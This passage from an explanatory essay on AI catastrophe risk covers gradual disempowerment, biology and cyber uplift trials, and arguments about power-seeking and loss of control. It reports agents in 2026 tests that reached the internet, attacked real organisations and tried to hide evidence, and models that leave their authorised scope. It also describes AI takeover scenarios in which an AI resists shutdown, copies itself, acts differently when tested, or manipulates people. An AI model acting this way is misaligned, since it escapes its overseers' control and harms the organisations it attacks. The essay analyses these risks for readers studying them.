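If society repairs 25% of the accumulated damage each year, the total never exceeds 20 points. If it repairs only 5%, the total climbs toward 100 points and passes the threshold in the eighteenth year. Whether the same annual harm ends in catastrophe therefore depends on how quickly society repairs the damage. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, but expects society to become less able to correct itself as the disruptions accumulate.

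Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that both she and Kulveit and colleagues underestimate these corrections, because they include only feedback that makes things worse and treat the public as passive. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 to demand rules on AI. The workers AI threatens today are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in Europe, the United States and China because their laws and welfare systems differ, which would make a uniform worldwide decline unlikely. He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which people's reactions to the expected arrival of superintelligence become strong enough to change how AI develops. A prediction of disempowerment could then lead people to prevent it.

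Both papers allow for some resistance but predict that it will fail. In one of Kasirzadeh's feedback loops, citizens oppose surveillance and their government responds with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could help states predict and suppress protests, and that competition would eliminate firms that resist. Differences between countries may not help either if those that hand the most control to AI gain an advantage over the others.

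Jedlička acknowledges that past recoveries don't guarantee future ones. We know about them partly because we live in the societies that survived. He also notes that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. Conflict over AI could become one of the disruptions Kasirzadeh worries about.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that the slow pace is another reason for optimism. People would understand the problem better as it developed, and AI could help them solve it, so much of the work can wait. This argument is persuasive for harms that people can see and still have the power to stop, but less so for relative disempowerment, because rising living standards could hide the loss of power until those who wanted to reverse it had little left.

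### What would make the loss permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and argue that each needs its own explanation. Disempowerment is existential only if people have lost every realistic means of regaining their influence, so a long period of bad government doesn't qualify if people can eventually end it. An argument for extinction must explain why nobody survives, even though people live in very different places and conditions. Evidence for one step of such an argument doesn't automatically support the next.

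Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, and each has a 50% chance of happening if the previous ones have. The chance of all five is about 3%. But if the first two steps weaken society so much that each of the other three has a 90% chance, the chance of all five rises to about 18%. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is in effect that the steps reinforce each other in this way. The evidence on bias, false information and job loss concerns only the first steps, and there are no comparable data on the later ones.

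Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks now spread quickly, but not that they are irreversible, since economies and supply chains largely recovered.

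*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes how gradual disempowerment could become permanent. Institutions treat human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more decisions to AI. People then lose the skills needed to challenge those decisions, which makes further delegation look more sensible. The argument is theoretical, and a society could interrupt the process by continuing to train people and giving them the authority to overrule the AI.

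People have regained political power before, but those cases may not apply to a world with far more capable AI. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, changed from autocracies to democracies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this happened partly because both governments had to educate their citizens and give them legal rights for the countries to develop. A government that got its revenue, officials and soldiers from AI would not face the same pressure.

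## Help with weapons and cyberattacks

AI could also contribute to a catastrophe much faster if people used it to attack one another. Uplift is how much an AI system's help improves a person's success at a task. The main fear is that uplift will let many people carry out attacks that used to require rare expertise.

### How researchers measure uplift

A test of a model's knowledge doesn't measure uplift, because people might find the same facts with a search engine or be unable to use them. A randomised trial is more informative. Researchers divide people into two groups at random, give only one group the AI, and compare the results:

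uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

Trials measure how much AI helps people who are already trying to carry out an attack. Marginal risk is broader, because AI could also lead more people to try. If 100 people attempt an attack and 5% succeed, there are five successful attacks. If AI leaves the success rate at 5% but encourages another 100 people to try, there are ten. A trial can't detect that increase because the researchers give everyone the same task.

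### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, run in the summer of 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 participants could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

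The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The measured uplift was slightly negative, but nine successes are too few to show whether AI helped or hindered. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

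The researchers then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). If 10% of people succeeded without AI, about 14% would succeed with it, but the figure could plausibly be from 7% to 26%.

Participants with AI also tended to get further before they failed. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. On another task the models often recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI lost some confidence in it, while the people without it grew more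 convinced that it would have helped them.

### Why the trial doesn't prove that AI is safe

The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect on such a difficult task. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 19% of people would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Given how few succeeded, they calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

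The results also apply only to novices, who had four hours of training in using language models. A trained biologist could ask better questions and recognise wrong answers. However, the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so even the few people who succeeded did not show that they could complete such a project.

The models used in the trial are now several generations old. Newer ones may make fewer mistakes, or novices may still fail because they lack practical skill. We can't tell from the trial which is true. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

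For newer models, the public often has to rely on the developer's judgement. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones that could do far more damage. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, the company wrote that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. This is consistent with the trial, which tested beginners and older models. But Anthropic evaluates its own product and profits from releasing it, so its judgement can't replace an independent trial with a control group.

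### Attacks on simulated networks

Researchers can test a model's skill at hacking more directly than its skill at laboratory work, because a model can carry out the whole attack on a computer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated company networks for these tests. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps from first access to full control, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It did so in three of ten attempts. Across all ten, it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model.

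AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and also completed a second network, Cooling Tower. Neither network had active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore built harder networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

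| Simulated network | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

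The counts for the two Astra models come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and leave out one run that a technical fault cut short. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

AISI also measures the longest tasks, in hours of expert work, that models complete at least 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. The estimate is uncertain at the upper end because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

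Several features of the Zero Energy test made it easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error placed the models further inside the network than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result is not proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he added that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI expects that a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

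These tests measure what a model can do alone. Help Net Security points out that AISI did not measure uplift, or how much the models would help a human attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra would save only time and money for a skilled hacker who could break into the network anyway, but it might give a beginner an ability they never had.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI classifies its models' hacking ability under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

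In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. OODA Loop reported that in September the company classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models to receive that label. This is again a developer's judgement of its own model, although outside tests are consistent with it. The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

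A Critical model may still refuse to help with an attack. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten would work would be 59%. OpenAI therefore also monitors conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

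Such controls don't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best open models performed about as well on AISI's individual hacking tasks as closed models from four to five months earlier, according to The Decoder. In 2025 they had been six to ten months behind. The gap was wider on the simulated networks, and AISI cautions that open models may not match the most recent jumps as quickly. If they do match them as quickly, a developer's safeguards will delay wide access to these skills by only months.

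### Attacks outside the laboratory

Cyberattacks were common before AI could carry them out. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts. The NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing what they want (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

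Attacks involving AI seem to be increasing quickly. The NCSC received more reports of them in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the increase may come from victims getting better at recognising AI or more willing to report it. The reports also don't measure how much risk AI adds, because some of the attacks would have happened without it.

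### Whether superintelligence would add much

If people can cause a catastrophe with today's tools, superintelligence might make little difference. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) argues that an intelligence is only as dangerous as the things it controls, such as weapons, laboratories or an army. A superintelligence with no connection to the world would be harmless, but Stalin, who was not superintelligent, killed about a million people in two years because he controlled the Soviet security services. Software that exceeds human ability in only one or a few fields, which Sotos calls "savant" software, could help people use the same dangerous technology sooner. He worries most about biotechnology, because far more people could misuse it than could start a nuclear war.

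The argument depends on how probabilities combine. Let b be the probability that people cause a catastrophe in a given period and s the probability that a superintelligence does. If the two are independent, then

total risk = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − s)

added risk = total risk − b = s × (1 − b)

Suppose s is 0.5. If b is 0.3, the superintelligence adds 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 to the probability of catastrophe, for a total of 0.65. If b is 0.9, it adds only 0.05, for a total of 0.95. The second increase is smaller because catastrophe was already very likely and a probability can't exceed 1.

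The conclusion therefore requires a high baseline risk, which Sotos doesn't establish. In one of his examples, 3,000 biologists know how to end civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. Civilisation then has an even chance of surviving for 231 years. One more such biologist, or an equally dangerous superintelligence, would shorten this by only 28 days. But the biologists' combined risk over 20 years is only about 6%. Sotos also considers a much more hostile superintelligence, with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which would raise the 20-year risk to 66%.

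Sotos replies that the number of dangerous people could be much larger. He counts about 180,000 scientists who published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, civilisation would have an even chance of lasting 3.8 years. It has survived more than five years since he wrote, but this is only weak evidence against him because his formula gives that outcome a probability of about 40%. He is less convincing in assuming that anyone with this publication record could create such a disease, and he acknowledges that his figures are speculative. He also expects software to spread the ability to many more people. There is little sign in the laboratory trial that this had happened by mid-2025, since about 95% of the novices with AI failed to complete even the simplified core tasks.

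A high baseline would be a good reason to deal with the human threat first. If the risk from humans, b, is 0.9 and the risk from superintelligence, s, is 0.5, removing the superintelligence would lower the total risk from 0.95 to 0.9, while removing the human threat would lower it to 0.5. But superintelligence would add more to the total risk as people got better at preventing their own attacks. If society reduced b from 0.9 to 0.3, the risk added by superintelligence would rise from 0.05 to 0.35.

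The formula also assumes that superintelligence leaves the human threat unchanged, but it could help attackers, defenders or both. The table starts from a human risk of 0.6 and uses a 0.1 chance that the superintelligence itself causes a catastrophe.

| Effect on the human threat | Human risk afterwards | Total risk | Change in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.64 | +0.04 |
| Helps attackers more | 0.8 | 0.82 | +0.22 |
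| Helps defenders more | 0.3 | 0.37 | −0.23 |

Sotos expects defence to lag behind attack in biology. A disease can spread before anyone has a vaccine, and defenders must prepare for every method when an attacker needs only one. Defenders have a better chance with software, because they can use the same models as attackers to find and close security holes first. They have to act quickly, though, and the NCSC now urges organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days.

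Sotos's practical advice is more convincing than the claim in his title. Restricting access to dangerous technology would protect against people who might misuse it, and might also slow down a superintelligence, which would need time to obtain or build what it lacked. But he treats the collapse of civilisation and human extinction as the same outcome. People might recover from a collapse caused by other people, but a hostile superintelligence could still be around to prevent recovery. It could therefore greatly increase the risk of extinction even if it added little to the risk of collapse.

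## Loss of control over systems with goals of their own

Few people would deliberately build a hostile superintelligence like the one in Sotos's calculation, so the usual worry is that developers will build one by accident while trying to make something useful. They might then lose control of it, meaning nobody could correct or stop it. The argument comes mainly from Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets it out step by step.

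### From a wrong goal to a struggle for control

It is hard to tell a machine exactly what one wants. Russell compares the problem to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that he couldn't eat. The health software that predicted costs instead of illness had the same kind of fault.

Developers of language models don't write down a goal. They train a model until it scores well. As Carlsmith (2021) notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, this shows how the model behaves in training but not what goal it has learned. Suppose a company trains an agent to handle complaints and rewards it whenever a customer stops writing. The agent might learn to solve customers' problems or to wear customers out, and the two could look the same during training. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists a further condition,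 that some systems will be able to detect whether they are in training or in use. Such a system could behave well during tests and differently in use.

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning the thing a system ultimately aims at. If so, we cannot count on a highly intelligent system to recognise a bad goal and drop it. Carlsmith gives the example of a program whose goal is to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent makes it better at losing and gives it no reason to start trying to win.

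Systems with different final goals may still behave alike, because some things are useful for almost any purpose. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. His examples include staying in operation, acquiring resources, becoming more capable and keeping one's goals unchanged. An agent that runs a warehouse as cheaply as possible can't do so after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown even if it feels no fear. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes in random order, there is a 90% chance that it must keep running to reach the top-ranked one.

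Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to theorems that turn this idea into mathematics. Even the simple example depends heavily on its assumptions, because developers don't choose goals at random. They could train the agent to value shutdown. But if it valued shutdown more than continuing its work, it would have a reason to provoke people into switching it off, and if it valued shutdown less, it would have a reason to resist. Yudkowsky considers this one of the main obstacles to training an agent that accepts correction, according to a reader's reply to Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

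A system with a reason to resist correction would also need the ability to do so. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to improve its own design would set off an "intelligence explosion". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, also expects AI to pass through the human level quickly. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) points to the board game Go, in which AI went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest within a year. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days. But Go has fixed rules and a program can practise by playing against itself, while a system working on medicine would often have to wait for experimental results.

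A superintelligence with the wrong goal would probably foresee attempts to change that goal or shut it down, and act first to prevent them. Carlsmith contrasts this with ordinary accidents. Radioactive waste is hard to contain, but it doesn't look for ways around the containment. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build a superintelligence with methods similar to today's.

### Whether more intelligence would bring better goals

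Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that this reasoning uses "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that AI will outsmart humanity assumes general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to reflect on their goals and give up bad ones. The orthogonality thesis assumes only instrumental intelligence, skill at reaching whatever goal one already has. A machine with general intelligence might question whether it should make paperclips, while one with only instrumental intelligence might never escape human control. If so, the two premises can't be combined to support the conclusion.

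One reply is that a system could be dangerous without being intelligent in every sense. Carlsmith considers systems that are better than the best humans at some of the tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. Such a system might understand ethics as well as any philosopher and use the knowledge only to predict what people will do. Intelligent people have committed atrocities with clear plans and a good understanding of their victims. Reflection doesn't guarantee good goals either, because a system would judge each of its goals by the others it already had.

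The orthogonality thesis gives us a reason not to rely on intelligence to make a system good. Its defenders sometimes overstate what else it supports. We can't use it to predict how often training will produce a bad goal, because that depends on the methods developers use.

### Carlsmith's multiplication

Carlsmith tried to estimate how likely such a catastrophe is by 2070. He considered systems that have advanced skills, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. He assigned a probability to each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true.

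| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People are able to build such systems and can afford to | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
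| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third probability is fairly low because Carlsmith thought that training might remove most tendencies to seek power and that tests would reveal many of the remaining problems. He also expected smaller failures to come first and prompt people to act, which is one reason the fourth isn't higher. The damage in the fourth premise equals about six Hurricane Katrinas. That would be a terrible disaster but very far from the end of human power, so he gave the fifth premise only 40%.

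Raising either of the 40% figures to 80% doubles the total. If it were certain that people would build such systems, the other five numbers would still give only 7.9%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the individual premises. He advises readers to treat all these figures as tentative, partly because most of the people he discusses the subject with share his concern.

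### Long chains of premises

Critics often object that extinction by AI requires too many things to go wrong. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call it extremely unlikely, partly because it depends on dubious assumptions about how life, technology and society will develop. Multiplying the probabilities seems to support their view, since each additional premise that is less than certain lowers the overall probability.

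Nate Soares of MIRI thinks estimating risk by multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises can mislead. People hesitate to give extreme probabilities, so the result depends on how many premises the argument has. Someone who has no idea and answers 50% every time gets 12.5% with three premises and 1.6% with six, even if both versions describe the same catastrophe.

People may also fail to consider what they would learn if the earlier premises came true. Suppose that a catastrophe requires two safeguards to fail, and that there is an even chance that AI is hard to control. If it is hard, each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each safeguard therefore has a 50% chance of failing overall, but the chance that both fail is 41%, not the 25% found by multiplying 50% by 50%. This is because, once the first safeguard has failed, AI is probably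 hard to control, which raises the chance that the second fails to 82%.

Carlsmith knew of this problem and also wrote a version with three premises. Soares put his own numbers into it.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| The unsafe ones disempower humanity | 20% | 95% |
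| All three | about 5% | 77% |

Both men used the same three premises, so the number of premises can't explain this gap. Most of it comes from their estimates for the last two. If Soares kept his 85% for the first premise and accepted Carlsmith's other numbers, he would get 6%. Soares believes a system mainly needs to think very well to overpower humanity, since it could design new technology and hire people over the internet to build it. Carlsmith expects a system that wants power to face more obstacles in getting it.

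Soares recommends breaking the case for survival into steps, as is done with the case for catastrophe. If survival requires three things and each has a 50% chance, the probability of catastrophe is 87.5%. Carlsmith answers that humanity might survive without all three, for example because a mediocre research community solves a problem that turns out to be easy. He adds that some stories do require many unlikely events, such as a lightning strike during a shark attack shortly after a lottery win. Multiplying the probabilities of the premises is therefore reliable only if catastrophe requires every premise and each probability assumes the earlier premises are true.

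### Checkpoints on the way to a takeover

Richards and colleagues also argue that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. It would depend on people for energy, chips and repairs, so killing them would be self-defeating until machines could do everything from mining to laying internet cables. Robots are improving more slowly than software, and each major step towards a fully automated economy would give people a chance to reconsider, as would a proposal to let AI control weapons of mass destruction.

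The essay also disputes that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. A counterexample is the Late Devonian period, when the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably contributed to the extinction of many animals. Others have made the case for checkpoints more bluntly. The psychologist Steven Pinker advises against building a doomsday computer. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI killing them and turn the computers off.

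Swoboda and colleagues doubt that such checkpoints would help once a superintelligence existed. By definition it would be better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking. It could earn money on financial markets, get people to work for it and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to shut it down. It could also become so important to power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause chaos. Richards and colleagues suggest people could learn to resist manipulation the way they learn to recognise phishing, but participants in the persuasion experiments were bad at noticing an AI's false claims.

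This reply relies on a quick inference from greater intelligence to success. Carlsmith notes that a chip factory costs billions of dollars and that large building projects are hard to hide. A system that outperformed every individual expert might still lose to large organisations that had reliable AI of their own. But an AI's dependence on people protects them less than Richards and colleagues suggest, because an AI that needed workers could keep them alive and still refuse to let them correct it.

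Swoboda and colleagues consider the checkpoint before superintelligence more promising. To use it, developers would have to recognise that their next system was dangerous and all refrain from building it. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in 2023, none of the leading laboratories joined.

### The argument from human frailty

Another objection is that AI is dangerous, and could become an existential risk, only because people are careless, ignorant or malicious. On this view, correcting these failings would reduce the risk, and we have good reason to correct them anyway because they already do harm. There would then be little need to spend much on studying takeovers by a superintelligence.

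Swoboda and colleagues agree that more careful people would prevent many serious harms, but they don't think the conclusion follows. Researchers may have to study the disasters that human failings could cause to find out which failings matter most. An engineer can't tell which shortcuts in building a reactor are dangerous without knowing how reactors melt down.

A catastrophe might also happen without anyone doing anything obviously wrong. For example, several research groups that don't know of each other could publish advances that are harmless separately but dangerous together. A defender of the argument can call this lack of coordination a failing too, but if every bad outcome counts as a human failing, the advice to avoid failings gives no guidance.

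Some failings may also be impossible to correct in time. People usually learn to handle a technology from its accidents, but they might get only one chance with a superintelligence. Leading experts disagree so strongly about the danger that some of them must be badly wrong, and nobody can yet show which ones.

### The record up to 2025

In late November 2025, El Louadi argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that none of the conditions for a catastrophe had appeared in the sixty years since Good's prediction. Progress from self-improvement had levelled off after a cycle or two, and people had devised every major design advance. He took models' flattery of their users as a sign of too much deference rather than hostile goals. He also found that annual gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly research and development spending rose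 from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion over roughly the same period.

The MMLU figures are weak evidence of a slowdown, because no model can score above 100% and gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit. Most of the sixty years since Good's prediction are also uninformative, because a computer from 1985 couldn't have redesigned itself whether or not Good was right. Flattery isn't reassuring either, because a model that flatters people has learned to please them when its developers wanted it to inform them.

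El Louadi's claim about self-improvement, that progress comes only from people, has partly held up. It is harder to maintain now that Claude does a growing share of Anthropic's research, but none of that work has been fully autonomous.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had attacked real organisations during tests. The best-known case is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet during the test, but they gained access to it. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* reports that the agents also tried to hide evidence of what they had done. METR concluded that the agents' main goal seemed to be finding out how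 the test's scoring program worked.

This resembles the behaviour Bostrom predicted. Nobody gave the agents the goal of breaking into another company, but they treated it as a useful step towards the goal they had. Their attempt to hide it suggests that developers can't rely on agents to reveal when they have gone beyond their task.

Anthropic's disclosures are weaker evidence about goals. In July the company said that three of its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. ABC News notes that in the attacks disclosed by Anthropic and Meta, the models had internet access because the developers had granted it, on purpose or by mistake. A model instructed to attack a practice target may reach a real one simply because someone connected the wrong network. That would be human error, although the organisations were still breached.

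In all these tests, the developers had removed safeguards to find out what the models could do, so the incidents don't show how often the versions that customers use would behave this way. Daryl Flack, a security consultant quoted in ITPro's *AI risk decoded*, warns against treating demonstrations under controlled conditions as evidence that AI is about to escape human control. His warning applies to most laboratory results, but in the Hugging Face case the controls failed.

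At the end of September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. ITPro attributed the decision to a decline in monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Both problems may have contributed.

The decision supports the case for checkpoints, because the developer noticed a problem before release and acted on it. But it concerned one product at one company, and stopping a dangerous superintelligence would require every capable developer to hold back. If models become harder to monitor, developers will find it harder to notice the next problem.

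### Scores, mistakes and lasting goals

An agent that pursues a high score in a test can do serious damage, but it has no obvious reason to pursue anything beyond the end of the test. To take over from humanity, a system would probably need a lasting goal that it pursues across different tasks. To show that a model had such a goal, researchers would need to find it working towards the same unintended goal in unrelated situations, or resisting attempts to change that goal. The Hugging Face attack and the misconfigured tests can both be explained without one.

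Carlsmith points out that a system with a lasting goal might behave well for years, because open resistance would lead people to shut it down. Good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of safety in a system that understands its situation. But sceptics can fairly ask what evidence would count against the theory if both good and bad behaviour are compatible with it. Researchers could make progress by examining how models work internally, or by giving them what appear to be chances to act unobserved.

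None of the systems in these incidents was a superintelligence. They were very good at hacking, but that is only one field. The OpenAI agents also failed to hide their actions from investigators. In *AI could possibly end humanity*, Broad and Metz (2026) note that companies can still switch off systems that go wrong. They describe the fear that future systems will resist being switched off as hypothetical for now. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told them that he worries far more about a virus escaping from a laboratory than about an AI doing so.

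AI systems could cause smaller disasters without being superintelligent or having lasting goals. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology told ABC News that vague instructions might next lead a swarm of agents to attack hospitals. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to make people more careful, and such an attack could be one of them.

The incidents could therefore move his estimate in either direction. Suppose someone raises the first premise from 65% to 95% because AI has advanced so quickly, and the third from 40% to 60% because of the attacks. The total rises to 11%. If they also expect the attacks to lead to better precautions and lower the fourth premise from 65% to 45%, the total falls to 8%. There is much less reason to change the fifth premise, that such failures will grow until people permanently lose power, because that would take systems far more capable than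 any involved in 2026.

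## Why the abilities and failures of stronger systems come as surprises

Developers can predict fairly well how much a larger language model will improve on average, but they often can't predict which new things it will be able to do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes this combination as risky. Predictable improvement encourages companies to build ever larger models, even though the models' unpredictable abilities make it hard to foresee what happens when people use them.

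### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gave the correct token a probability p, the loss for that token is −log p, which is zero for a perfect prediction and grows as p falls. Averaged over a large body of text, the loss falls smoothly as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power together. Researchers describe this with scaling laws such as

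loss = (c/N)^a

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and researchers estimate c and a from smaller models. If a is 0.1, every tenfold increase in N cuts the loss by about 21%. A company can therefore calculate roughly what loss it will get for its money before it starts training.

Particular abilities don't follow such a simple curve. GPT-3, a family of OpenAI models from 2020, got less than 1% of three-digit additions right in every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models scored below 30% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, until they reached 6 billion parameters. The largest, with 280 billion, scored 60%.

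Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a model's abilities to predicting the weather, since a season's average temperature is much easier to predict than the temperature on one day. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and models go from failing each task completely to mastering it at a different model size. If those sizes are evenly spread, the average score rises steadily, one point at a time, but nobody can tell from it which task models will master next.

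### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. The paper lists dozens of examples. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that its design was at fault. PaLM, a later model, succeeded without a change to that design when it grew from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters. A model's failure at one size is therefore weak evidence that a larger model of the same kind will fail too.

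A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent. Then

P(whole task correct) = pⁿ

| Reliability per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
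|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

A model whose reliability on each step rises steadily from 80% to 99% goes from failing most ten-step tasks to completing most of them. Small tests make this change look more abrupt. At 50% per step, the model completes one ten-step task in a thousand, so it has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 tasks.

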